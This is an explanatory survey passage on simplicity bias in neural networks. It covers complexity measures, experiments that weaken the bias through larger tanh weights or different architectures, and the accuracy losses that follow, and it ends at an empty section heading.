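# Accuracy losses when neural network training is pushed away from simple solutions

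## Simple and complex functions, and how training can be pushed from one to the other

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a neural network and its training procedure to fit data with simple functions. Many researchers regard it as a main reason neural networks work well on examples outside their training data. Several groups have tested that view by weakening or reversing the bias and measuring how much accuracy the network loses.

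A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a label, using many adjustable parameters (weights and biases). Training starts from random parameter values and changes them in small steps to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the correct ones. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Modern networks often have many more parameters than training examples, and SGD routinely brings them to a zero-error fit, in which the network classifies every training example correctly. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks can memorize even random labels on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, in not much more time than they need for the real labels. In *Deep learning generalizes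 because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) asked why networks that can fit labels without any pattern still generalize when the labels have one.

### Many functions fit the same data

A binary function on three-bit strings assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight inputs from 000 to 111. Suppose the training set contains four of these inputs: 000 and 010 with the label 0, and 101 and 111 with the label 1. The other four outputs can each be 0 or 1, so 2⁴ = 16 functions fit the training set perfectly.

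| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training label | 0 | | 0 | | | 1 | | 1 |
| Regular function | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Irregular function | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The regular function copies the first bit. The irregular one has no easily seen pattern in its list of outputs, though it has a logical formula, since a function of only three bits can't be very disordered. Both make no errors in training and differ only on 001 and 110, which are two of the four unlabeled inputs. If the first bit is the true rule, the irregular function gets two of those four inputs right, which is also the average over all sixteen candidates.

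With C classes and a test set of T inputs, the number of functions that fit the training set is C to the power T, so it grows exponentially with T. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trained on 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit strings, which left about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit. For comparison, they used an unbiased learner, which picks uniformly at random among these functions, and its predictions on the other 64 strings were no better than chance.

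A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it arrive at some of these functions rather than others. The bias can come from the architecture, the optimization method, the loss or an added penalty. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) use an older distinction between restriction bias and preference bias. A restriction bias rules functions out altogether, as a linear model rules out every curved boundary, while a preference bias leaves them available and ranks them. The networks in the Boolean experiments can express all or nearly all functions on their inputs, so their bias is mainly one of preference. No inductive bias is good for every problem, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that all learners do equally badly on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible target function. A bias towards simple functions helps to the extent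 that the true function is simple.

### Measuring the complexity of a function

Function complexity means how irregular the mapping from inputs to outputs is. It is different from the number of parameters, since a network with a billion weights all set to zero computes a constant. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found that extra width, meaning more units per layer, did not change the complexity of the functions that random networks compute, although it changes what a network can represent after training. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), larger networks often favour simpler solutions despite their greater expressive power. Making a network bigger is therefore not a reliable way to make its solutions complex.

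In classical statistical learning theory, simplicity is a property of a whole class of functions. The theory's theorems guarantee a small gap between training error and true error when the class is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that no comparable theorem covers the simplicity of the single function that training returns, which is why the experiments matter.

The ideal measure of a function's complexity would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the function's list of outputs. No general method can compute it, so researchers use stand-ins, three of which recur in this literature.

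Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity measures how poorly the list of outputs compresses. The algorithm reads the list from left to right and cuts it into words. A word ends as soon as the stretch since the last cut has no copy that starts earlier in the list (a copy may overlap the stretch), and whatever is left at the end counts as one more word. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, defined the version that the Boolean experiments use. For a list x of n bits, with N(x) the number of words,

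C_LZ(x) = log₂(n) × [N(x) + N(x read backwards)] / 2.

Lists of all zeros or all ones are assigned the value log₂(n), because counting words would overstate their complexity. The regular function above, 00001111, splits into three words in each direction, 0 | 0001 | 111 forwards and 1 | 1110 | 000 backwards. Multiplying three words by log₂(8) = 3 gives an LZ complexity of 9. The irregular function, 01001101, splits into five words in each direction, 0 | 1 | 00 | 11 | 01 forwards and 1 | 0 | 11 | 00 | 10 backwards, so its LZ complexity is 15.

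Fourier complexity suits functions of continuous inputs. Teney and colleagues evaluate the network on a regular grid of points and write the result as a sum of waves of different frequencies k, each with a coefficient f̃(k). The measure is the average frequency, weighted by the size of the coefficients:

C_Fourier = Σ k·|f̃(k)| / Σ |f̃(k)|,

where both sums run from k = 1 to the highest frequency that the grid can resolve. A smooth function has most of its weight on low frequencies and a low score. To apply the measure to the toy functions, treat the eight inputs as evenly spaced points on a line. The coefficients of the regular function at frequencies 1 to 4 have sizes 2.61, 0, 1.08 and 0, which gives 1.59. Those of the irregular function are 0.77, 1.41, 1.85 and 2.00, which gives 2.84.

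Total variation is the summed absolute change of the output along a straight path between two inputs. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, introduced it into this line of work because Fourier decompositions need delicate implementation. They draw two training inputs, place points x₁, x₂, …, x_m along the line between them, and compute

|f(x₂) − f(x₁)| + |f(x₃) − f(x₂)| + … + |f(x_m) − f(x_{m−1})|,

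then average over many such pairs. This approximates the integral of |f′| along the path, and in their tests it correlated closely with a Fourier-based measure. The regular toy function changes once along the line and the irregular one five times.

A third function also fits the toy training set, the one that copies the last bit.

| Function | Outputs | LZ complexity | Fourier complexity | Total variation |
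|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first bit | 00001111 | 9 | 1.59 | 1 |
| Copies the last bit | 01010101 | 9 | 4.00 | 7 |
| Irregular | 01001101 | 15 | 2.84 | 5 |

The last-bit function is as simple as the first-bit function by compression, but it is the most complex of the three by frequency and total variation. These measures will always disagree in this way about a rapid but perfectly repetitive pattern. Placing bit strings on a line exaggerates the disagreement. If the inputs are listed with the last bit leading, the first two rows swap their Fourier and total variation scores, while the LZ values do not change. In practice the measures usually disagree less. Teney and colleagues report close correlations among Fourier, polynomial and compression measures on random networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues report the same for LZ complexity, the length of the shortest logical formula and two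 measures of sensitivity to flipped bits, though with visible differences. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) also treats the notions of simplicity in the literature as inequivalent. A claim that one network is "simpler" than another should therefore include the name of the measure.

Each measure also has limitations. A short program can generate the digits of π, but LZ complexity rates them as highly complex because a compressor can't distinguish them from noise. Total variation captures changes only along the sampled paths. Other experiments use purely local quantities, such as the Jacobian norm, which is the size of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs.

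### Where the bias comes from

The best evidence that architecture alone can produce a simplicity bias comes from untrained networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random parameters, up to 10¹⁰ times, for a small network with seven binary inputs and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies spanned many orders of magnitude, and every function that appeared often had low LZ complexity. In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2019) proved a version of this result for wide random networks, showing that an input of n bits typically lies at least about √(n / (2π log n)) bit flips from the nearest input with a different label. The bias depends on the activation function, however. Teney and colleagues found it in random ReLU networks at any depth and weight size, but in networks with tanh or sine activations it faded as the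 weights grew.

Gradient descent appears to add its own bias toward simple functions. In simplified linear networks with small initial weights, it learns the strongest components of the solution first, one at a time, so complexity rises gradually. Researchers disagree about how much this adds to the architecture's bias, and the answer seems to depend on the amount of data. Peleg and Hein sampled random weights until a network fitted its training set of up to 32 examples, and the resulting networks generalized worse than those trained with SGD. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimated the performance of random sampling with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, and found that the advantage of gradient-based training generally shrank as the training set grew. Probably both the architecture and the optimizer contribute, with the optimizer's share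 largest when data are scarce.

### Ways to weaken it

A complexity-raising intervention is any change meant to make the learned function less simple. The experiments use five.

- Larger initial weights. In networks with the tanh activation, Mingard and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the random initial weights from 1 to as much as 8, which makes simple functions less probable under the prior over functions, the distribution of functions that randomly drawn weights produce.
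- A different architecture. The activation function is the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its summed input; ReLU passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero. Experimenters replace it, or multiply its input by a constant, the prefactor. In their 2025 work Teney and colleagues went as far as learning a new activation function for each dataset.
- A chosen starting point. Training begins from parameters that already compute a complex function, and the network and the loss stay as they were.
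- A penalty on the loss. An extra term makes simple or smooth solutions costly, and SGD has to fit the training set under that handicap. The same device with the opposite sign pushes towards simplicity, which allows a test in both directions.
- An ensemble objective. Several networks train together, and the objective rewards disagreement among them, so that they cannot all end in the same simple solution.

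Changing the optimizer could be a sixth way to push training away from simple functions. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, an idealised form of the newer optimizer Muon. In the same linear networks, the spectral method learns all components at once, without the gradual rise in complexity seen with ordinary gradient descent.

None of these changes is guaranteed to make the learned function more complex, so the experimenter has to measure its complexity. Changing the activation or the size of the weights also alters other properties of the network.

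### What counts as an accuracy loss

A drop in test accuracy is hard to attribute to the kind of function a network learned if the altered network also fits its training data less well. Large weights and unusual activations can make optimization harder, and a network that has not finished learning will do badly on new examples for that reason alone. To hold training fit equal, Mingard and colleagues trained every network to zero error on the same number of inputs and then immediately recorded its errors on the rest, so any difference must come from which of the fitting functions the network reached. Similarly, Teney and colleagues chose the prefactor because it imitates larger weights without their side effects on optimization.

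Mingard and colleagues distinguish the question of why large networks generalize at all from that of how to improve a network that already generalizes reasonably well. Which question an accuracy loss is relevant to depends on its size. A fall towards the accuracy of the unbiased learner is relevant to the first, while a fall of one or two percentage points is relevant to the second, where many details of training can have effects of that size.

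Accuracy also depends on the choice of test data. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples from a different source. In the toy case, the first bit equals the last in all four training inputs. If the first bit is the true rule, the last bit is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so after a shift. The function that copies the last bit scores 100% on new examples from the training source and 0% on the four inputs where the two bits differ. The irregular function, which has higher LZ complexity than either copying function, scores 100% on new examples from the training source and 50% on those four inputs.

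This is why part of the literature treats simplicity bias as a defect. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, define it as the tendency of deep models to over-rely on simple features, and cite it as a potential reason for limited out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization. This definition concerns which input features a network uses, whereas the three measures above concern the shape of the whole function. Teney and colleagues built a test that connects the two. They placed a band of colour beside images of handwritten digits and made the training labels proportional to both the digit and the intensity of the colour, so that a network could succeed by reading either. On data like the training set, a network that had learned to recognise digits would have the same accuracy as one that had learned only to read the colour. Teney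 and colleagues distinguished the two with one test set that kept the link between digit and label but randomised the colour, and another that kept the link between colour and label but randomised the digit.

The amount of training data can also change which function a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models learning as compression, where a more complex function is preferred only if it shortens the description of the labels by more than it lengthens the description of the function. A simple spurious feature is preferred when there are few examples, but with many examples a complex feature can shorten the description of the labels enough to be preferred instead. An intervention that reduces accuracy at one training set size could therefore reduce it less, or not at all, at another.

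## Training tanh networks from larger random weights

Random ReLU networks mostly compute simple functions, and trained ReLU networks generalize well, but that doesn't show that the bias toward simple functions causes the good generalization. Mingard and colleagues point out that earlier studies could hardly change the strength of this bias, so some other property of the networks might have been the cause. In their 2025 study in *Nature Communications*, they use tanh networks, in which the size of the initial weights controls how strong the bias is.

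### The prior over functions

The prior over functions describes a network before any training. It depends on the architecture and on the distribution P_par(Θ) from which the experimenter draws the initial parameters Θ:

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(Θ) = f] · P_par(Θ) dΘ.

The bracket equals 1 if the network N with parameters Θ computes the function f, and 0 otherwise. The integral is therefore the share of random parameter settings that give f. For Boolean functions, a positive network output counts as 1 and any other output as 0. Mingard and colleagues estimated P(f) from 10⁸ random draws of the parameters.

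There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, Boolean functions of seven bits, so each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all were equally likely. In a tanh network whose initial weights have a standard deviation σ_w of 1, the probabilities lie close to the curve P(f) = 1/(128 ln 2 × rank), where the most frequent function has rank 1. On that curve, the most frequent function appears about once in every 89 random draws of the weights, and the next one half as often. The probabilities for a ReLU network are almost identical.

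The frequent functions are simple, as Valle Pérez and colleagues had found for ReLU networks. The upper limit they gave on a function's probability falls exponentially with its complexity K, as P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK+b), where a and b are the same for all functions. Because this is only an upper limit, a simple function can still be rare. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of the study, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) report that on five-bit inputs, the function whose outputs repeat 1001 eight times never appeared in 10⁸ draws, despite its low LZ complexity.

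### From order to chaos

The tanh function squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. It leaves small inputs almost unchanged and is nearly flat for large ones. In a chain of units that each multiply their input by a weight w and apply tanh, starting values of 0.1 and −0.1 shrink only to about 0.097 and −0.097 after ten units when w = 1. When w = 8, they reach 0.66 and −0.66 after one unit and are practically 1 and −1 after two. A large weight makes a unit behave almost like a switch, which exaggerates small differences between inputs near its switching point.

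The units in a layer have different random weights, so they switch at different points. Two bit strings that differ in one position fall on opposite sides of some of these points. The next layer adds up the resulting differences and amplifies them again. After enough layers, the network's outputs for two similar strings are nearly unrelated. Researchers call this the chaotic regime, and larger weights and more layers push a network further into it. In the ordered regime, where the weights are small relative to the biases, differences between inputs shrink from layer to layer until the network's outputs are nearly the same for all inputs.

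The preprint shows that in an infinitely wide and deep tanh network, the correlation between the outputs for any two different inputs goes to zero as σ_w grows. The output for each input is then an independent coin toss, so every function on m inputs has the same probability, 2⁻ᵐ, and the simplicity bias is gone. Real networks don't reach this limit, and Mingard and colleagues leave open how fast the bias fades as networks approach it.

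ReLU networks respond differently because ReLU(cx) = c · ReLU(x) for any positive number c. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by 8 multiplies the output by a positive constant, so the sign of the output and the Boolean function stay the same. With biases this holds only approximately, but the measured prior of ReLU networks still barely changed with σ_w.

### Errors on simple and complex targets

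The main experiment used fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer. The networks had ten hidden layers of 40 tanh units, which is provably enough to express every function of seven bits. Mingard and colleagues chose target functions with a range of LZ complexities. For lists of 128 outputs, this measure runs from 7 for a constant function to about 179, the highest value among 10⁸ random lists.

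For each target, they trained 1,000 networks, each from fresh random weights. They trained each network to zero error on a new random selection of 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the other 64. The priors cover σ_w from 1 to 8, and the main comparison is between σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8.

The unbiased learner had an error of 50% whatever the complexity of the target, because exactly half of the functions that fit the training set assign 0 to any given test input. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ_w = 8. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both kinds of network did poorly. (The paper presents the errors of the networks as graphs, without stating values.)

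With σ_w = 1, the function that training produced most often was typically simpler than the target, whereas with σ_w = 8, the learned functions were typically more complex than the target.

The same pattern appears in the preprint when the networks are trained with a squared-error loss and the Adam optimizer, on 32, 64 and 100 training inputs. These networks had to be 128 units wide because those with 40 units did not converge. Additional data helped the networks with σ_w = 4 and σ_w = 8 more than those with σ_w = 1, presumably because the bias has less influence when there is more data. In further runs, adding layers to networks with large weights increased their errors, as expected if the chaotic regime is responsible.

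The choice of targets is a weakness of the main comparison. To obtain simple targets, Mingard and colleagues shuffled lists containing a fixed number of ones and kept examples at each level of complexity. The simple lists are mostly lopsided, meaning that nearly all inputs have the same label, so a network that merely favoured lopsided functions would also do well on them. The researchers acknowledge in the preprint that their method favours lopsided lists, and for some further tests they use balanced targets made by repeating a short pattern.

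The results on balanced targets are mixed. With 16 of the 32 five-bit inputs as training data, a network with σ_w = 1 could learn the function that repeats 0011, which copies one input bit. It generalized less well on the function that repeats 1001, which depends on whether two input bits are equal, and did worse than chance on parity, which depends on whether the number of ones in the input is even or odd. With seven-bit inputs and 100 training examples, the networks generalized well on both the 1001 function and parity. LZ complexity is therefore an imperfect guide to which functions a tanh network learns easily, particularly when data are scarce.

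Pointing (2024), in *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?*, found a clearer case of the same problem. A quantum neural network encodes its input in a quantum state and trains the settings of a quantum circuit that acts on it. With two of the encodings tested, the circuits favoured lopsided functions, although they seemed to favour functions of low LZ complexity, and they made many errors on simple balanced functions such as 0101 repeated. With a third encoding, every function was equally likely whatever its complexity, and the network learned poorly. This last result agrees with the tanh experiment, even though the two kinds of network are very different.

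### Why a modest change in the prior matters

The networks with σ_w = 8 still have a strong simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the networks' prior makes the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. The networks nevertheless generalize badly on simple targets because complex functions are so numerous.

There are 2^K programs of K bits, so the number of functions whose shortest description has K bits grows roughly as 2^K. Let P(K) be the probability that a random network computes some function of complexity K, whichever one it is. If each individual function has a probability proportional to 2^(−aK), then

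P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K).

With a = 1, the probability of each function falls exactly as fast as the number of functions grows as complexity rises, so P(K) is flat. With a = 0.8, the functions of complexity 100 are together 2^(0.2 × 80) = 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times as likely as those of complexity 20. The table compares these two levels for several values of a. The values are illustrative, not measured on any network.

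| a | One function at K = 20 compared with one at K = 100 | All functions at K = 100 compared with all at K = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ times as likely | equally likely |
| 0.9 | 4.7 × 10²¹ times as likely | 256 times as likely |
| 0.8 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ times as likely | 65,536 times as likely |
| 0 | equally likely | 1.2 × 10²⁴ times as likely |

Even at a = 0.8, a random network is far more likely to compute any particular simple function than any particular complex one. But there are so many more complex functions that the network will almost always compute one of them. Weakening the bias from a = 1 to a = 0.8 therefore greatly changes what the network typically computes, even though it only slightly changes the ranking of individual functions.

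The measured priors resemble the two cases. With σ_w = 1, P(K) was nearly flat over the range of complexities that the random networks produced. With σ_w = 8, it rose steeply with complexity, and no function appeared twice in 10⁸ draws from the ten-layer network.

The estimate of 10²⁵ is less certain than these observations. It implies that each of the simplest functions would come up about once in 30 trillion draws, so Mingard and colleagues had to extrapolate from the more complex functions they saw. They checked the extrapolation on five-bit functions, of which there are only about 4 billion. Constant functions did appear among those draws at σ_w = 8, and P(K) again grew exponentially. The rule that there are 2^K functions of complexity K is also only approximate for LZ complexity, which exaggerates differences among the most complex lists.

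### Excluding complex functions by force

If a weakly biased learner makes errors because there are so many complex functions, removing those functions should reduce its errors. Mingard and colleagues tested this by setting a maximum complexity K_M and discarding every learned function above it. They applied the limit to both kinds of tanh network and to the unbiased learner, using 100 of the 128 inputs as training data. That left 28 test inputs, so 2²⁸ (about 268 million) functions fit the training data, few enough for a computer to go through one by one.

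When K_M was below the target's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit the training set. Test error was lowest when K_M equalled the target's complexity. Raising the limit further made all three learners more prone to error. The unbiased learner's error grew in proportion to K_M. The error of the networks with σ_w = 1 hardly rose, because these networks rarely arrive at complex functions even without a limit. At σ_w = 8, according to the preprint, the errors could become as large as those of the unbiased learner.

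Among 10,000 samples, Mingard and colleagues found no solutions with an LZ complexity below about 70 when σ_w = 8 and none above about 70 when σ_w = 1, although both sets of trained networks fitted the same target without error.

A standard theorem of learning theory accounts for the behaviour of the unbiased learner. If a learner chooses from a set H of functions and fits m training examples without error, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error is at most

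(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where |H| is the number of functions in the set. Since |H| grows roughly as 2^(K_M), each extra unit of allowed complexity raises this limit by ln 2 / 100, or about 0.7 percentage points, when m = 100.

The theorem's guarantee depends on how many functions are allowed, not on how simple each one is. The preprint gives the example of all seven-bit functions that output 1 on exactly 32 inputs. This set is more than a hundred million times smaller than the set of all functions, so the theorem gives it a better guarantee, yet many of its members are highly irregular. The complexity limit works because there are few simple functions. The gap between classes and single functions that Sterkenburg and colleagues point out therefore remains.

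A related theorem applies more directly to networks with no complexity limit. It bounds the error at roughly −ln P(S) / m, where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training set S and m is the number of training examples. For the unbiased learner with 64 binary labels, P(S) is 2⁻⁶⁴ and the bound is 69%, which is worse than guessing, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A network gets a better guarantee if its prior gives more weight to functions that fit the data, so a preference for simple functions helps only if the functions that fit are simple.

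### Predicting trained networks from untrained ones

The argument so far concerns random networks, and Mingard and colleagues use Bayes' rule to connect it to the trained networks that produce the errors. They start from the prior, drop every function that gets a training label wrong, and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. This predicts how often each function should turn up if training only picked functions that fit the training labels, in proportion to their prior probability.

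Doing this for 2¹²⁸ separate functions is impossible, so they group functions by complexity. A function with a fraction ε of wrong outputs fits a random training set of m examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ. An exact count for 64 of 128 inputs shows how sharply this selects. A function with one wrong output fits half of all training sets, and one with ten wrong outputs fits about one in 1,500. The prediction for each complexity level is

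P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)ᵐ,

where the average covers the five functions with the fewest errors at that level. The first factor depends only on the network and the second only on the data.

Mingard and colleagues compared this prediction with the functions that SGD found from 1,000 starting points and training sets. The predicted and observed distributions of complexity looked similar for both values of σ_w and for targets with LZ complexities from 31.5 to 143.5. Averaging over one function or fifty instead of five made little difference. They also trained only the last layer of networks 16,384 units wide, which closely approximates exact Bayesian inference for an infinitely wide network, and got similar distributions.

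A prior measured without any training thus predicts fairly well how complex the trained network's function will be, although it predicts only the distribution of complexity, not which function a network learns. In this system the optimizer seems to add little bias of its own, and SGD does not make up for the weaker prior at σ_w = 8. Mingard and colleagues accept that SGD can introduce useful biases in other settings, particularly by learning features, which infinitely wide networks of this type can't do.

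### Handwritten digits and photographs

In the second half of the study, Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks with layers of 200 units on 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, or 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. They used ordinary SGD, tested three depths, and again trained each network to zero training error. On both datasets, test error increased with the initial weight spread and with the number of layers.

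LZ complexity is hard to apply to images, so Mingard and colleagues used the critical sample ratio, which is the share of images for which a small pixel change can alter the predicted class. The ratio indicates how densely the boundaries between classes are packed. They computed it for 20,000 random ten-layer networks on 1,000 MNIST images. Raising σ_w from 1 to 2 made networks with a high ratio much more probable.

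They then made the task more complex by replacing some training labels with random ones. They trained 1,000 networks on 1,000 MNIST images with correct labels, and repeated this with 25% and with 50% of the labels corrupted. The more strongly biased networks did much better when all labels were correct, but their advantage shrank as more labels were corrupted. This matches the Boolean result that the advantage fades on complex targets.

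The evidence from images is nonetheless weaker than the evidence from Boolean functions. There are too many possible functions for the calculation that linked prior and training in the Boolean case, so Mingard and colleagues argue from the similarity of the patterns. They also knew of no earlier work comparing different complexity measures on these image datasets. The true functions are plausibly simple, but the evidence for this is indirect. For example, they cite an estimate that MNIST images, with 784 pixels, vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, and CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 input values, along about 35.

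The networks are also very different from those that practitioners use for images, and the training sets are small. According to the preprint, the results were similar when the learning rate, batch size and layer width were changed. Larger weights can affect other properties of a network besides its simplicity bias, so these results alone can't establish what caused the loss of accuracy.

### Criticism of the study

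The referees disagreed sharply in the *Peer Review File* that the journal published with the article. One called the seven-bit setting "extremely unrealistic" and did not change this view after the authors' reply. Mingard and colleagues answered that they chose a small model deliberately, as physicists do when they use a very simplified model of a magnet to explain real magnetism. They added that their network can express all 2¹²⁸ functions and can easily be made to overfit, which is the behaviour they set out to explain. This is a reasonable defence of the Boolean experiment as a test of the mechanism, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a modern network.

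Another referee, who found the Boolean analysis sound, asked where the transition to chaos occurs in these networks and whether anything special happens there. The referee also asked for smaller values of σ_w, and the published article reports broadly the same behaviour for values well below 1. However, Mingard and colleagues could not make the simplicity bias significantly stronger than in an ordinary network, so their results show the effect of weakening the bias but not whether strengthening it would help or harm.

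The referee also questioned how much remained to be explained, since theorists already understand generalization in infinitely wide networks relatively well. They can calculate how closely such a network's bias must match the target for the error to be low. Mingard and colleagues replied in the revised article that this calculation doesn't explain where the bias comes from or why it so often matches real data. The referee then recommended publication.

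Mingard and colleagues suggest that there may be fruitful links between the simplicity bias of neural networks and Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible computer program and gives shorter programs exponentially more weight. No computer can carry it out exactly, but some authors see its optimality properties as a justification of Occam's razor. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) rejects the idea that a network's prior is a stand-in for Solomonoff's universal prior as not very useful, and perhaps not even meaningful. On this view, a Bayesian analysis helps because it locates a network's restrictive assumptions in its prior, but those assumptions remain specific to the network.

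The measured errors do not depend on a link to Solomonoff induction, but the criticism does count against reading them as evidence that simplicity is always a correct guide. For example, Pointing's quantum networks with one encoding had a prior that happened to favour the parity function, and they had low error on it even though it is complex by the LZ measure.

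## Replacing ReLU and other parts that favour simple functions

The tanh experiments changed the initial weights and kept the architecture. That method doesn't work on ReLU networks, because the size of their weights hardly affects their bias toward simple functions. Weakening the bias in ReLU networks requires replacing parts of the network. *Neural Redshift*, by Teney and colleagues, identified which parts matter, and attempts to adjust simplicity bias through the architecture largely build on that study.

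### Measuring the complexity that an architecture favours

Teney and colleagues examine an architecture without training it. They draw random weights and biases, evaluate the network on a regular grid of inputs, and compute the complexity of the outputs. Most of these networks have two inputs and one output, so the outputs on a 64 × 64 grid form a small greyscale picture. A smooth function looks blurred in this picture, and an irregular one looks like noise.

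They draw each bias uniformly between −1 and 1, and each weight uniformly between −s and s, where

s = α × √(6 / (inputs to the layer + outputs of the layer)).

With α = 1, this is a common rule for setting initial weights, and it gives a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs weights between about −0.22 and 0.22. To study larger weights, Teney and colleagues raised α to 10 for ReLU, 20 for sine, 30 for Gaussian and 50 for tanh activations, in networks with one to six layers. Other weight distributions gave similar results.

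They computed Fourier complexity, LZ complexity, and a measure similar to Fourier complexity but based on polynomials. For LZ complexity, they rounded the outputs to ten levels before compressing them, because continuous outputs almost never repeat exactly. They also rescaled every measure from 0 to 1, so the values can rank architectures but have no meaning outside the study.

Nearly all ReLU networks with random weights had similarly low complexity. ReLU networks can represent complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights that random draws are very unlikely to produce. Teney and colleagues use "preferred complexity" to mean the typical complexity of an architecture's networks when their weights are random.

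### Which parts lower it and which raise it

| Part | Complexity of random networks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at every depth and weight size | Larger weights mostly just rescale the output |
| GELU, Swish, SELU | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight size | Shaped like ReLU, but rescaling is not exact |
| Tanh, Gaussian, sine | Rises steeply with depth and weight size | Larger inputs reach the flat or repeating parts of the curve |
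| Layer normalization | Nearly independent of weight size | It rescales each layer's values before the activation |
| Residual connections | Among the lowest, at any depth | Signals can bypass the activations |
| Gating | Rises with depth and weight size, even with ReLU | Multiplying signals creates higher frequencies |
| Width | No effect | The contributions of many units average out |

The effect of weight size is easiest to see with a sine activation. For x between −1 and 1, sin(αx) completes α/π waves, or about a third of a wave when α = 1 and more than six when α = 20. A second layer applies another sine to this output and bends every wave again, so depth adds to the effect.

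A gated layer multiplies two signals that it computes from the same input. The identity

cos(ax) × cos(bx) = ½ cos((a − b)x) + ½ cos((a + b)x)

shows why this raises complexity. Multiplying waves of frequencies 3 and 5 gives waves of frequencies 2 and 8, and 8 is higher than either input. Each further gated layer can add frequencies in the same way.

Layer normalization shifts and rescales the values in a layer so that they have mean 0 and variance 1. Making all the weights ten times larger therefore doesn't change the normalized values. Most versions then multiply these values by a learned constant, so training can still adjust the function's complexity by changing that constant. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, giving x + φ(x) instead of φ(x), where φ is the activation. This lets the signal pass through many layers with little distortion.

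Transformers, the architecture of current language models, combine several of these parts. Their attention layers multiply signals, which raises complexity, while their normalization and residual connections lower it. Teney and colleagues generated sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, and averaged the LZ complexity of 1,000 sequences for each variant. The standard model, which uses GELU, produced fairly simple sequences. ReLU made them simpler, while tanh and sine made them more complex. Teney and colleagues cannot explain some irregularities in the curves, but the main effects match those in the small networks.

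Some of this was already known. Valle Pérez and colleagues studied random ReLU networks in 2018, and Teney and colleagues credit Greg Yang and Hadi Salman with noting in 2019 that the bias toward low frequencies depends on the activation, weight size and depth. *Neural Redshift* added a comparison of many network parts under several measures, and the proposal that experimenters can choose the complexity to suit the task. Later published tanh experiments by Mingard and colleagues support the main findings, showing the same effect of weight size and depth on Boolean functions.

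The result on width is less certain, because width may have no effect in plain feedforward networks but still matter in transformers. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) found that random transformers became less sensitive to changes in their input as they grew wider.

### From random networks to trained ones

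The complexity of random networks is relevant to accuracy only if some of it remains after training. Teney and colleagues tested this by training networks to reproduce a 64×64-pixel photograph of a cameraman. Each network received the two coordinates of a pixel and predicted its brightness. They trained the networks on 40% of the pixels, then compared the full image each network produced with the original.

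ReLU networks smoothed away details and favoured large uniform areas, though they could produce a sharp edge where the training pixels required one. Tanh, Gaussian and sine networks with large initial weights filled the gaps with rapid fluctuations. In general, networks with more high frequencies before training also had more afterwards.

They then shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. The ReLU networks returned to low complexity. The other networks kept some of the complexity they had gained in training, so they must store part of it in the sizes of their weights. Training also produced a growing number of very large weights, so an activation's response to weight size matters throughout training, not just at the start.

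Trained ReLU networks fit this pattern less well, because they differed somewhat depending on the size of their initial weights, although random ReLU networks did not. Teney and colleagues suspect that large initial weights made optimization harder, but they did not test this separately.

Teney and colleagues conclude that an architecture with preferred complexity c produces trained networks of complexity g(c), where g is an unknown nondecreasing function. Of two architectures, the one whose g(c) is closer to the target's complexity should generalize better. Because g is unknown, experimenters have to find the best architecture for a task by trial. Matching the target's complexity is also not enough, since on modulo arithmetic some activations failed at every setting they tried.

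### The prefactor and the coloured digits

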